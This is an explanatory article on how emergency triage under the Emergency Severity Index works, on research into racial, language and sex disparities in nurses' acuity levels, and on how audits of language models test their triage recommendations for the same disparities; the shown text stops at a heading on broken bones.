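# Auditing AI triage recommendations for demographic disparities found in clinical practice

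## How emergency triage works and where a language model enters it

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive at an emergency department. A nurse gives each patient an acuity level, which largely decides who waits when patients outnumber beds. In the US, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the scale in 1998. It runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

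Studies of hospital records have found that these levels differ by race, language and sex among patients who look clinically alike. Hospitals are now piloting large language models, programs that read and produce text, to recommend a level, and researchers have begun to audit the models for the same differences. Readers need to know how nurses assign levels to understand such an audit, because the scale leaves much to the nurse's judgment.

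### Four decisions in order

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. A patient who is unresponsive or has a blocked airway is level 1, and treatment should start at once, without waiting for a full set of vital signs. Only treatments count as life-saving interventions, so the need for an urgent brain scan, which is a diagnostic test, does not put a stable stroke patient at level 1.

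If the answer is no, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. Level 2 covers patients who are stable but could easily get worse, patients with new confusion or lethargy, and patients in severe pain or distress. Examples include chest pain that might be a heart attack and a fever in someone on chemotherapy.

Everyone else is presumed stable and is sorted by expected workload rather than danger. The level depends on how many kinds of resource the department is expected to use before it can admit, discharge or transfer the patient. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Prescriptions and tetanus shots don't count. Local practice can also affect the level. A healthy 19-year-old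 with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that does not.

The nurse checks vital signs last, to catch patients who are sicker than they look. For an adult, the limits are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20, or blood oxygen saturation below 92%. These are "high-risk" vital signs in the current version of the scale and were "danger zone" vital signs in version 4. If a patient crosses any of these limits, the nurse must reconsider the triage level and may raise it to 2.

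Two of the Emergency Nurses Association's teaching cases show that a pulse over the limit does not by itself determine a patient's triage level. A 28-year-old woman has abdominal pain, a last period eight weeks ago, a pulse of 120 and low blood pressure. She moves up to level 2 because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. A 34-year-old woman has abdominal pain, vomiting and a pulse of 102, which is also over the limit, but she stays at level 3 because everything else is normal. No rule separates the two cases, so the nurse has to weigh all the findings together.

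The pain criterion is looser still. A rating of 7 out of 10 or more means that the nurse should consider level 2. Someone with an injured limb who reports 10 out of 10 can have ice and painkillers and wait, whereas someone with severe pain from kidney stones or a sickle cell crisis should get level 2. *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) let the nurse establish severe pain by clinical observation "and/or" the patient's rating. The 2023 edition calls for the patient's report, corroborated by observation, which makes the nurse's reading of the patient part of the test. The older version also suggested that nurses decide on level 2 by asking whether they would give the patient their last open bed. The association removed language of this kind because nurses in crowded departments had started grading patients by the beds available. It cites research that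 found nurses about 43% accurate on the high-risk question.

The level affects the patient's place in the queue and often the room, but it sets no fixed waiting time, unlike the levels of the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales. A level 1 patient goes straight to treatment. For a level 2 patient, the triage nurse normally tells the staff inside that a bed is needed, though some of these patients still wait because of crowding. Some departments send patients with less urgent levels to a separate treatment area. Assigning a level does not by itself trigger any tests, but patients who wait longer usually get their work-up later.

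Most patients are near the disputed boundary between levels 2 and 3. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Nurses had assigned 61% of the visits to level 3, and the largest group of patients rated less urgent than they were had been placed at level 3 instead of level 2.

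### Errors, and what they are errors against

Undertriage means assigning a less urgent level than the patient's condition warrants, which delays care for people who may be deteriorating. Overtriage means assigning a more urgent level than warranted, which takes beds and staff from other patients. Both definitions depend on which level the condition warrants, and studies determine that in quite different ways.

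Sax and colleagues judged triage decisions by what happened afterwards. They counted a level 3 patient as undertriaged if the visit involved a critical intervention, such as emergency ventilation or concentrated dextrose, and as overtriaged if it used fewer than two resources. By this standard, nurses mistriaged about a third of visits. Studies usually test the scale against death soon after the visit and admission to intensive care, according to *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, by Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025). Audits of language models often use a weaker standard. *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of five models for gender bias by Young and Matthews (2026), counts a model as undertriaging whenever it assigns a less urgent level than the original nurse did, whether or not the nurse was right.

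A disparity is a difference in care between demographic groups that their clinical condition does not explain. Disparities are hard to establish from hospital records, because no two patients are the same and the record never includes everything the nurse saw. Auditors can instead test a model on matched versions, which are copies of a patient case that differ only in a demographic detail. Young and Matthews change the patient from a woman to a man, with a new first name to match, and leave the complaint, vital signs and medications unchanged. If the model's recommendations favour one sex across many such pairs, the recorded illness cannot be the reason.

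Even so, some of these differences reflect real differences in medical risk rather than disparities. Abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman, for example, might be an ectopic pregnancy, which a man can't have. Young and Matthews left obviously sex-linked complaints out of their pairs, but many ordinary complaints also carry somewhat different risks for men and women.

### Measuring agreement

The standard score for comparing two sets of triage levels is quadratic-weighted kappa. It corrects for agreement that would arise by chance, and it punishes large gaps more than small ones by squaring the distance between the levels:

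$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of patients whom the nurse placed at level $i$ and the model placed at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two assigned levels independently, each at its actual overall rates. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take ten invented patients and two models, each of which matches the nurse on seven.

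| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients the nurse put at level 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Six patients the nurse put at level 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Two patients the nurse put at level 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Average squared gap, observed | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average squared gap, by chance | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.6/1.0 = 0.40 |

Placing one patient two levels off instead of one lowers kappa from 0.67 to 0.40. A third model that always answered "level 3" would match the nurse on six patients out of ten but have a kappa of zero, so raw accuracy can make a triage model look better than it is when most patients are level 3. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of errors. It would be the same if every error were toward undertriage in a mirror-image set of patients.

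Trained nurses tend to score in the 0.7s for agreement with one another. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of triage scales for children in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* and found a weighted kappa of 0.75 between nurses, with an uncertainty range from 0.55 to 0.87. But nurses can agree and still be wrong, whether they are triaging adults or children. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) gave 69 trained Swiss nurses 30 written cases from the official handbook. The nurses agreed well, at 0.78 on a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha, but they matched the handbook's answer only 59.6% of the time, undertriaging 26.8% of cases and overtriaging 13.6%. Only one of the 69 correctly triaged a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness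 of breath and fever. If a model is scored against the decisions of nurses trained in the same way, it can be marked correct for repeating errors they share.

### What the model reads

In these studies, a language model gets a short typed case, or vignette, and an instruction to apply the ESI. Young and Matthews supply the patient's name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications, and ask for a level from 1 to 5 with reasons. Other researchers also ask for outputs such as a referral clinic and a prediction of whether the hospital will admit the patient.

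The nurse has all that information and can also see the patient. Young and Matthews list what their vignettes lack: general appearance, effort of breathing, ability to walk, mood and alertness, what a companion or the ambulance crew reports, and how the symptoms developed. They therefore say that they test text-based level assignment, not triage. The missing information matters most at the top of the scale, where a nurse may need only a glance at skin colour and breathing. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, assigned level 1 to 1.6% of their cases, compared with 16.8% for nurses, and mostly chose level 2 instead. Some of the fault probably lies with the format, since the Swiss nurses, who were also working from paper, undertriaged 57% of their level 1 cases.

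Most of the audits draw their cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. It records triage level, complaint, vital signs, pain score, race, gender and medications, and it links to hospital data on age, admission, intensive care and death. It contains no names, so auditors who want names have to invent them. Among the 407,428 adult stays that Young and Matthews retained, 58.6% of the patients were White, 21.9% Black and 7.8% Hispanic.

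This is a single hospital, where nurses put about a third of patients at level 2, against roughly 18% in the Kaiser hospitals. It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from sicker patients and how much from local custom. Another weakness is that the levels are first assessments that nobody later corrected. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, another evaluation of language models for triage, contrasts them with a Korean dataset whose levels were reviewed afterwards by a panel of experts.

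### How accurate AI triage is now

The term "AI triage" covers two different technologies, risk-prediction tools and language models. Risk-prediction tools, which are older, learn from past records to estimate the probability of one outcome, such as a transfer to intensive care. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage in October 2026 and pooled four that predicted critical care or deterioration in adults. The combined AUC was 0.874, which means that, given one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, such a tool ranks the patient who deteriorated higher about 87 times in 100. This is a good result for ranking, but it doesn't establish where to draw the line between patients who wait and patients who don't. Ashour and El-Banna found that few studies reported performance at a usable threshold or tested the tool at other hospitals. The AUC also doesn't measure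 how well a language model assigns an ESI level.

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of language model triage on real visits. It compared the models' triage levels with those nurses assigned for 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in visits to a German university hospital. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the decision in structured steps reached the top of that range, which is about the level of agreement between nurses. The models were generally overconfident, and in 23% of cases their output varied substantially when tested for reproducibility.

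Results elsewhere are lower. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, where physicians do the triage. The best, DeepSeek, reached a kappa of 0.467 and the worst, a fast version of GPT-5, reached 0.176. The models generally tended to overtriage. Young and Matthews's five models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 on the Boston data. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Young and Matthews sampled evenly across triage levels and kappa depends on the mix of patients. Developers have since released newer models.

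Puzzlingly, kappa fell for all five models when Young and Matthews told them to reason step by step. For Gemini-3-Flash, it fell from 0.598 to 0.006, which is chance-level agreement. The prompted steps covered the complaint, vital signs and expected resources, but did not explicitly include whether the patient needed a life-saving intervention. That omission may explain part of the drop, though a fall to chance also raises questions about the set-up.

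All three studies score a model by how closely it agrees with the clinicians on duty. If those clinicians rated one group of patients as less urgent than their illness warranted, a model that did the same would score as more accurate.

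## Race, language and sex in the acuity levels nurses assign

In most large US studies, nurses gave Black patients less urgent levels than White patients with the same complaint. The average gap is usually small, around a tenth of a level, but studies have found it in single hospitals, a hospital network and the veterans' health system. Findings for Hispanic patients and for people who don't speak English vary more from study to study, and findings on sex vary even more. Researchers can't easily tell how much of any gap comes from illness that the nurse could see but nobody recorded.

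### The size of the gap

Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, studied five complaints at one academic hospital in Boston: abdominal pain, chest pain, breathlessness, nausea or vomiting, and falls. About 85,000 of the 204,064 patients in their records had one of these. All five are usually urgent, so differences in triage level are less likely to reflect some groups using emergency departments more for minor problems because they lack a family doctor. White patients got more urgent levels than Black and Hispanic patients for every complaint. For chest pain, the average level was 2.33 for White patients and 2.49 for Black patients. If every patient had been at level 2 or level 3, that gap would mean 16 more in every hundred Black patients than White patients were at level 3, where people usually wait.

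These averages account only for the complaint. In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) adjusted for many more factors in 389,835 visits to the same hospital between 2011 and 2019. They used propensity-score matching, estimating from each patient's recorded details how likely a patient with those details was to be Black, then pairing Black and White patients with nearly equal estimates. The two matched groups were similar overall in complaint, pain score, vital signs, time and means of arrival, and recent visits. Black patients' odds of being assigned an urgent level (1 or 2) were 0.76 times those of matched White patients. The figure was 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.89 for Asian patients. An odds ratio of 0.76 means that if nurses rated 40 of every 100 White patients as urgent, they would rate about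 34 of every 100 matched Black patients as urgent.

The matching variables that Coggan and colleagues list for triage omit age and oxygen saturation, which nurses are supposed to check when they use the scale. The odds of an urgent level were 1.86 times as high for patients in their sixties as for patients under 30, and White patients at this hospital tended to be older. The 0.76 figure may therefore overstate the gap between otherwise similar patients. The two studies also don't independently confirm each other, because they share a hospital and several years of records.

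Age is easier to examine in the larger follow-up, *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), which covered the same five complaints in 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in one network in the northeastern US. The median age was 56 for White patients, 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. Among all adults who had fallen, nurses rated Black patients 0.20 of a level less urgent than White patients. Among those under 50, the difference was 0.10, so age seems to account for about half of the overall gap. Age hardly mattered for chest pain, where the gap was 0.07 overall and 0.06 among the under-50s. There was no Black–White gap for breathlessness. Hispanic patients got less urgent levels than White patients for all five complaints, both overall and among the under-50s.

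Pooling seven hospitals creates a different problem, because hospitals differ in how they assign levels. White patients with chest pain averaged 2.33 in the single Boston hospital but 2.55 across the network. If Black patients more often went to departments that give everyone less urgent levels, the pooled figures would show a gap even if no nurse treated patients differently by race. Joseph and colleagues' 2023 study did not adjust for hospital. Differences between hospitals can't explain the gaps in the single-hospital studies, which were larger.

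Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015), in *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, dealt with it in another way. They had 359,642 visits by 129,991 veterans to 22 Veterans Affairs emergency departments, all for inflammatory or musculoskeletal conditions, and they knew which of 774 nurses had assigned each level. Their model, simplified, is:

$$\text{level} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Black} + \beta_2\,(\text{Black}\times\text{male}) + \dots + u_{\text{patient}} + w_{\text{nurse}} + \varepsilon$$

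The dots stand for the patient's age, sex, other ethnic groups, heart rate, breathing rate, pain score and substance-use diagnoses, and the nurse's age, sex and experience. The term $w_{\text{nurse}}$ accounts for how strict each nurse is with all patients. Since a nurse mostly works in one department, it should also account for most of the difference between hospitals. The model therefore roughly compares patients whom the same nurse saw. Vigil and colleagues estimated $\beta_1$ at 0.026 and $\beta_2$ at 0.056, so nurses rated Black women about 0.03 of a level less urgent than White women, and Black men about 0.08 less urgent than White men. For Hispanic men the difference was 0.01.

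Veterans are an unusual population, over 90% male in this sample, but they are useful to study because they have equal access to the system and all spoke enough English to serve in the armed forces. Insurance and language are therefore poor explanations for the gap. Differences between nurses accounted for 21% of the variation in levels, more than the 13% that came from the patients' characteristics. Given how the model is built, some of that 21% is probably hospital custom. Variation between nurses also doesn't necessarily produce a disparity, since a nurse can make errors by being equally strict with everyone. Vigil and colleagues caution that vital signs probably don't give an adequate picture of how ill someone is.

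### Using the physician's later work as a check

A triage level is partly a forecast of the work ahead. If nurses rate Black patients as less urgent because those patients really are less ill, the physicians who see them afterwards should find less to do. Joseph and colleagues therefore set the levels beside each visit's work relative value units, a billing measure of a physician's effort that rises with scans, procedures and intravenous drugs. The reasoning is that of an outcome test, which judges a decision by what followed it. Their two studies gave opposite answers:

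| Patients with chest pain | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 2016–2020: average acuity level | 2.33 | 2.49 | 2.48 |
| One hospital: average physician work | 3.56 | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| Seven hospitals, 2019–2023: average acuity level | 2.55 | 2.62 | 2.68 |
| Seven hospitals: average physician work | 3.55 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

Nurses at the seven hospitals seem to have underestimated how urgently Black patients needed care. They assigned less urgent levels to Black patients with chest pain than to White patients, but the Black patients then needed about a fifth more work from physicians, although they were younger. The difference in work remained among patients assigned level 3. For breathlessness at that level, physicians did 3.76 units of work for the average Black patient and 2.86 for the average White patient.

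In the single hospital, Joseph and colleagues found that physicians also did less for the Black and Hispanic patients, who had been given less urgent levels, even when only level 3 patients were compared. This could mean that these patients were less ill and the nurses had rated them correctly. It could equally mean that physicians did less than the patients needed, perhaps because the nurse's rating influenced them. Joseph and colleagues took the finding as a sign of disparity in the physicians' evaluations. In 2023 they took the opposite pattern as a sign that the disparity at triage was worse than it looked. Both interpretations are reasonable, but because either pattern can be taken as evidence of bias, other evidence is needed to tell what the pattern means.

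Extra work can also reflect uncertainty instead of illness. In the seven hospitals, patients with chest pain whose main language wasn't English got slightly less urgent levels, 2.62 against 2.59, but physicians then did much more work for them, 4.38 units against 3.70. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a hurried nurse may skip the interpreter and miss something, while a physician who can't get a clear history orders a scan to be safe. This may explain part of the result for Hispanic patients, because about half of them had a main language other than English. It explains little of the result for Black patients, 89% of whom had English as their main language. Differences between hospitals might explain some of the result for Black patients, if they more often used departments where physicians do more for everyone.

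Results differ again for hospital admission. Coggan and colleagues compared patients with the same acuity level and similar complaints, vital signs and underlying disease, and found that Black patients had 0.74 times the odds of admission that White patients had. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic children at level 2 or 3 were also less likely to be admitted than White children at the same level. If admission is a fair measure of illness, nurses had rated these patients as more urgent than they were. But the gap is not evidence of this if physicians set a higher bar for admitting them. Similarly, when a group is assigned lower acuity but then receives more tests and treatment, this is good evidence that nurses underestimated the group only to the extent that physicians order tests and treatment even-handedly.

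### Grading nurses by what happened afterwards

Some treatments are less open to this doubt, because physicians rarely give them without a pressing reason. Sax and colleagues built their standard for mistriage partly on such treatments. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses went through structured rounds of consultation to agree on which drugs, procedures and events signal critical illness, and ranked them in four grades. Grade 1 is a life-saving step in the first hour, such as putting a patient on a ventilator, and also includes a direct move to intensive care and death in the department. Grade 2 covers the same events later in the visit and some further drugs and procedures. The algorithm takes the most critical grade a patient reached, adds the count of resources used, and compares both with the level the nurse gave:

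| Level the nurse gave | Undertriaged if the visit involved | Overtriaged if the visit involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two resources and nothing of grade 1 or 2 |
| 2 | anything of grade 1 | fewer than two resources |
| 3 | anything of grade 1 or 2 | fewer than two resources |
| 4 | more than one resource, anything of grades 1 to 4, or admission | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, anything of grades 1 to 4, or admission | (not possible) |

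Sax and colleagues revised the definitions using more than 400 patient records. Pairs of clinicians then judged 200 more without seeing the algorithm's results, and their judgments matched those results 96% of the time. The disagreements came from factors hard to capture in a database, including pain, long specialist consultations and social difficulties.

By this standard, Black patients had an 18% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, after adjustment for hospital, age, vital signs, other illnesses and neighbourhood poverty. Undertriage was rare, so the absolute difference was roughly half a percentage point of visits. Black patients also had a 5% higher risk of overtriage. Nurses therefore made both kinds of mistake more often with Black patients, and some of these mistakes would cancel out in a comparison of average acuity levels. Hispanic and Asian patients did about as well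 as White patients. Patients whose main language wasn't English had slightly less undertriage than English speakers.

Adjusting for hospital matters because rates of undertriage varied threefold between the 21 departments. But the algorithm still relies on what clinicians did later. If physicians order fewer tests for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, as several studies that Joseph and colleagues cite have found, more Black patients will finish the visit with fewer than two resources. The algorithm then marks a correct level 3 as overtriage. It also counts a level 3 patient as correctly triaged if nobody recognised a dangerous infection and the patient therefore got no emergency drugs. For any group that physicians undertreat, this kind of standard will tend to make undertriage look rarer and overtriage more common than they were.

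Studies of children show how much findings of mistriage can depend on the standard used to judge nurses' decisions. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* describes an analysis of more than a million children's visits in northern California in which nurses assigned the correct level in only 34.1% of visits and overtriaged 58.5%. A standard that classifies most decisions as wrong may not reflect what nurses are trying to do.

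In children, undertriage is linked more clearly to language than to race. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, classified 74,564 visits for mental and behavioural problems. Nurses undertriaged White, Black and Hispanic children at nearly equal rates (8.5%, 8.3% and 8.1%), but the rate was 10.4% for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English. The research network PECARN says in its summary for families, *not all kids are triaged equally*, that Black and Hispanic children were more likely to have their needs underestimated. The raw rates don't show this, so the claim presumably rests on adjusted comparisons. Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, found 1.6 times the odds of undertriage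 for families who preferred Spanish and 1.5 times for those who preferred another non-English language. They note that this contrasts with earlier work in which Black patients were at highest risk.

### Complaints that leave room for judgment

If nurses' triage decisions are biased, the bias should be most visible when they have to rely on what the patient reports. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 297,355 visits to an urban academic hospital between 2016 and 2019. The hospital had not yet adopted a formal ESI protocol, so the study's outcome is whether nurses, following local guidelines, sent patients to a low-, middle- or high-acuity area.

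Overall, Black patients had 0.76 times the odds of going to the high-acuity area, and Hispanic patients had 0.87 times the odds. For complaints that patients report themselves, the odds ratios for Black patients were 0.77 for chest pain, 0.79 for breathlessness and 0.83 for pain of any kind. There was no such gap for complaints defined by a measurement, with ratios of 1.08 for fever and 0.99 for low blood pressure. Patients who arrived under a stroke alert, or with the type of heart attack that sets off an emergency protocol, all went to the high-acuity area regardless of race.

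This is roughly what one would expect if nurses gave less weight to what Black patients told them, though Peitzman and colleagues also list differences in how people describe symptoms, trouble getting an interpreter, and crowding. The evidence for "no gap" is uneven. The fever estimate has an uncertainty range of 0.85 to 1.37, so a modest gap is possible. The estimate for confusion or reduced alertness, which other people usually report, is based on 638 visits and has a range of 0.44 to 2.54, so a large gap in either direction is possible. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* also reports that Black patients had lower odds of an urgent level than White patients. The biggest differences were between levels 2, 3 and 4, where nurses have more discretion than at level 1, which is often assigned on objective grounds.

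Peitzman and colleagues adjusted for whether the hospital admitted, observed or discharged the patient, presumably to compare people who turned out about equally ill. But disposition comes after triage and may depend on it, since a patient in the high-acuity area gets more attention and may be more likely to be admitted. Physicians may also use different standards for admitting Black and White patients. If they admit Black patients only when they are sicker, the admitted Black patients ought to have gone to the high-acuity area more often than the admitted White patients, and a ratio of 0.76 understates the gap. If they admit some Black patients because nobody can arrange follow-up care outside the hospital, the admitted Black patients are less ill and 0.76 overstates the gap. Coggan and colleagues did not adjust their triage results for disposition and also found 0.76, which is some reassurance,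 although they measured a different outcome.

These adjustments cannot rule out that the nurse saw something the record lacks, but an experiment can. In *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, researchers filmed four triage cases from the ESI handbook, each with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor playing the patient. They showed each nurse one randomly chosen version of each case. The 191 nurses, from five emergency departments, undertriaged 18% of the White patients, 22% of the Black patients and 24% of the Hispanic patients. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients (range 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (range 0.91 to 2.56).

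The Hispanic result is barely statistically significant, and the Black result is not significant. Only 24% of the invited nurses responded, and the three actors differ in more ways than race. Still, the script fixed how ill the patient was, and the differences are in the same direction as those in hospital records. This makes it less plausible that unrecorded illness explains the whole gap, though it may well explain part of it.

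### Sex, chest pain and stroke

Men tend to get more urgent levels than women. In the Boston records that Coggan and colleagues analysed, men had 1.16 times the odds of an urgent level, and the pattern held within every racial group they examined, from 1.10 among Asian patients to 1.24 among Hispanic patients. Peitzman and colleagues found a ratio of 1.26 overall and 1.55 for chest pain. Among measured complaints, their ratio was 1.03 for fever but 1.21 for low blood pressure, which is close to the 1.27 for breathlessness, a reported complaint. The difference between reported and measured complaints is therefore less clear for sex than for race.

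Men and women with chest pain don't face the same danger, so equal triage levels may not be the right target. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, followed 64,404 patients in Western Australia, where nurses use the five-category Australasian Triage Scale. Among men and women paired by similar age and medical history, nurses put 2.1% of the men and 0.9% of the women in the most urgent category. They put 12.5% of the men and 14.5% of the women in the three least urgent categories. Within 30 days, about 9% of the men in the full group had died or been diagnosed with a heart attack or unstable angina, compared with about 4% of the women. On those figures, good triage would produce some difference in urgency between men and women.

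Stewart and colleagues then looked only at matched patients who went on to have one of these outcomes, 1,213 of each sex. Nurses had placed 8.2% of the men and 7.7% of the women in the top category, and the overall distribution did not differ significantly. This is the strongest evidence that nurses weren't missing women's heart disease, but they had placed 44 women and only 28 men in category 3 or 4, and these numbers are too small to be conclusive. The count would also have left out women who survived a heart attack that nobody diagnosed. The Australian guidance also tells nurses to put chest pain that is probably cardiac in category 2, where they placed 85% of all the patients, so they had less room to differ than they would under the ESI.

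Stroke also has firm triage instructions. In *Lack of Gender Disparities in Emergency Department Triage of Acute Stroke Patients*, Madsen, Choo and colleagues (2014) studied 537 patients who arrived at one US stroke centre within six hours of their first symptoms. They reported that nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to 92.1% of the women and 93.6% of the men. After adjustment for stroke severity, age and other factors, sex made no significant difference to the level or to whether the patient got a critical care bed. Patients with atypical symptoms, such as nausea or general weakness, had three times the odds of being assigned level 3.

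Madsen and colleagues think that stroke protocols, which alert physicians and neurologists when a patient arrives, may explain the equal treatment. That would fit Peitzman and colleagues' findings on stroke alerts. But the study had no comparison group without protocols, and its sample of 537 patients was too small to rule out a moderate difference. It also selected patients by final diagnosis, so it excluded any stroke that the hospital missed altogether. However, non-White women had 4.8 times the odds of White women of going to a non-critical bed, a difference that would be hidden in an average across all women, though the range was very wide (1.6 to 14.1).

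Averages can also conceal a difference that changes direction along the scale. In *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs*, Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues analysed 273,151 visits to the university hospital in Bordeaux, where nurses use a French five-level scale. Women were more likely than men of the same age to get the less urgent level when the choice was between 2 and 3, but the more urgent level when it was between 4 and 5. They adjusted only for age and the nurse's sex, not for complaint or vital signs, and they say nobody can infer mistriage from the figures. Sax and colleagues, whose standard for mistriage does use later care, found that women in California had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men. That standard would miss women whom physicians undertreated, so it can't settle whether nurses mistriage women either.

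Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues also interviewed ten triage nurses in Bordeaux and Paris. Most knew the stereotype that men complain more than women, without necessarily believing it, and some spoke of "Mediterranean syndrome", a label for patients whom staff suspect of dramatising pain. They said they tried to set such ideas aside. They were more open about age, saying that when the department was busy they might give elderly patients a more urgent level than the rules called for, to spare them four or five hours in a hallway.

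### The benefit of the doubt

Upgrades like these are kind, and the scale allows them, but they might also account for part of the racial gap. A nurse can give a patient the same level as a strict reading of the ESI's written rules, a more urgent one, or a less urgent one. A racial gap in the final levels can come from any mixture of these decisions. For example, nurses may move lower-risk patients up more often when the patients are White, in effect giving them the benefit of the doubt.

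The studies above do not establish that this happens, and most of them could not have detected it. Take two invented groups of 100 patients, in each of which the rules put 20 people at level 2 and 80 at level 3:

| | White patients | Black patients, if nurses miss illness | Black patients, if nurses grant fewer upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 20 whom the rules put at level 2, nurses put at level 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
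| Of the 80 whom the rules put at level 3, nurses move up to level 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Average level | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The last two columns have the same averages and the same share of patients with an urgent level, but for different reasons. If nurses miss illness, ten people who need prompt care are waiting for it. If nurses grant fewer upgrades, everyone who is high-risk under the rules has the right level, and the unfairness is in which lower-risk patients are upgraded. This still does harm, because in a crowded department each lower-risk patient at level 2 competes for a bed with someone who needs it more.

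Nurses could also appear to miss serious illness more often in Black patients because they upgrade more lower-risk White patients. Peitzman and colleagues found that, among patients who were in the high-acuity area at the end of their visit, Black patients had 1.47 times the odds of having started somewhere less urgent. A difference like this could arise even if nurses recognised serious illness equally well in both groups. Suppose there are 100 very ill patients of each race, and nurses send 80 of each to the high-acuity area on arrival and move the other 20 there later. Suppose nurses also send 50 lower-risk White patients and 20 lower-risk Black patients there on arrival, and these patients stay. Then 20 of the 150 White patients and 20 of the 120 Black patients in the area were moved there late, which gives an odds ratio of (20/100) ÷ (20/130), or 1.3.

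If nurses move lower-risk White patients up more often, White patients should have more overtriage, but Sax and colleagues, in a large study, found slightly more among Black patients. The hospitals and measures differ between studies, and fewer tests for Black patients could alone produce the pattern that Sax and colleagues saw. Nurses may also have this habit in some places and not in others, or not have it at all.

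Testing the idea on hospital records would mean turning the ESI's rules into an algorithm, which is awkward because the high-risk question and the pain criterion both require judgment. Anyone coding them has to draw a line that the handbook leaves open. A patient who counted as "moved up" might have been grey and sweating, with nothing in the record to show it. Even if White patients got more upgrades, the reason could be unrecorded illness, provided it was more common among lower-risk White patients than among Black patients whom the rules classify the same way. That could happen if, for instance, the White patients were older and the algorithm ignored age. It would help to know how upgraded patients of each race fared afterwards, though outcomes that physicians decide need the usual caution.

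Because upgrades may be uneven across groups, an audit of a triage model needs both serious emergencies with a known right answer and less remarkable cases. The emergencies can show whether the model misses a heart attack more often when the patient is Black, but a model could pass that test perfectly and still upgrade patients unevenly. The unremarkable cases should come in matched versions and sit near the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Preferably they should depend on a reported symptom such as pain, because that is where nurses' own decisions diverged most clearly. The audit also needs the correct level for each case under the triage rules, and separate counts for each group of how often the model assigns a more urgent level than the rules call for and how often it assigns a less urgent one. Scoring only undertriage would miss uneven upgrades, because a patient who misses out on an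 upgrade hasn't been undertriaged.

Uneven upgrades would also change how a disparity should be corrected. If the gap between Black and White patients comes from upgrades, the White patient's level is the one that departs from the rules, although auditors often treat it as correct and ask why the Black patient's is lower. Moving everyone else up to match it would equalise the groups, but it would also put more lower-risk people at level 2 and make the sickest patients wait longer behind them.

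## Who gets pain relief, from clinicians and from language models

After triage, staff decide whether to give a patient a painkiller and how strong it should be. US hospital records show that Black and Hispanic patients have often received fewer opioids (strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone) than White patients with similar complaints, and in some hospitals they more often received no painkiller at all. Pain is hard to study because no test measures it, so treatment depends partly on whether the clinician believes the patient. Some of the best-known studies therefore look at an injury for which the clinician's belief hardly matters.

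### Broken bones

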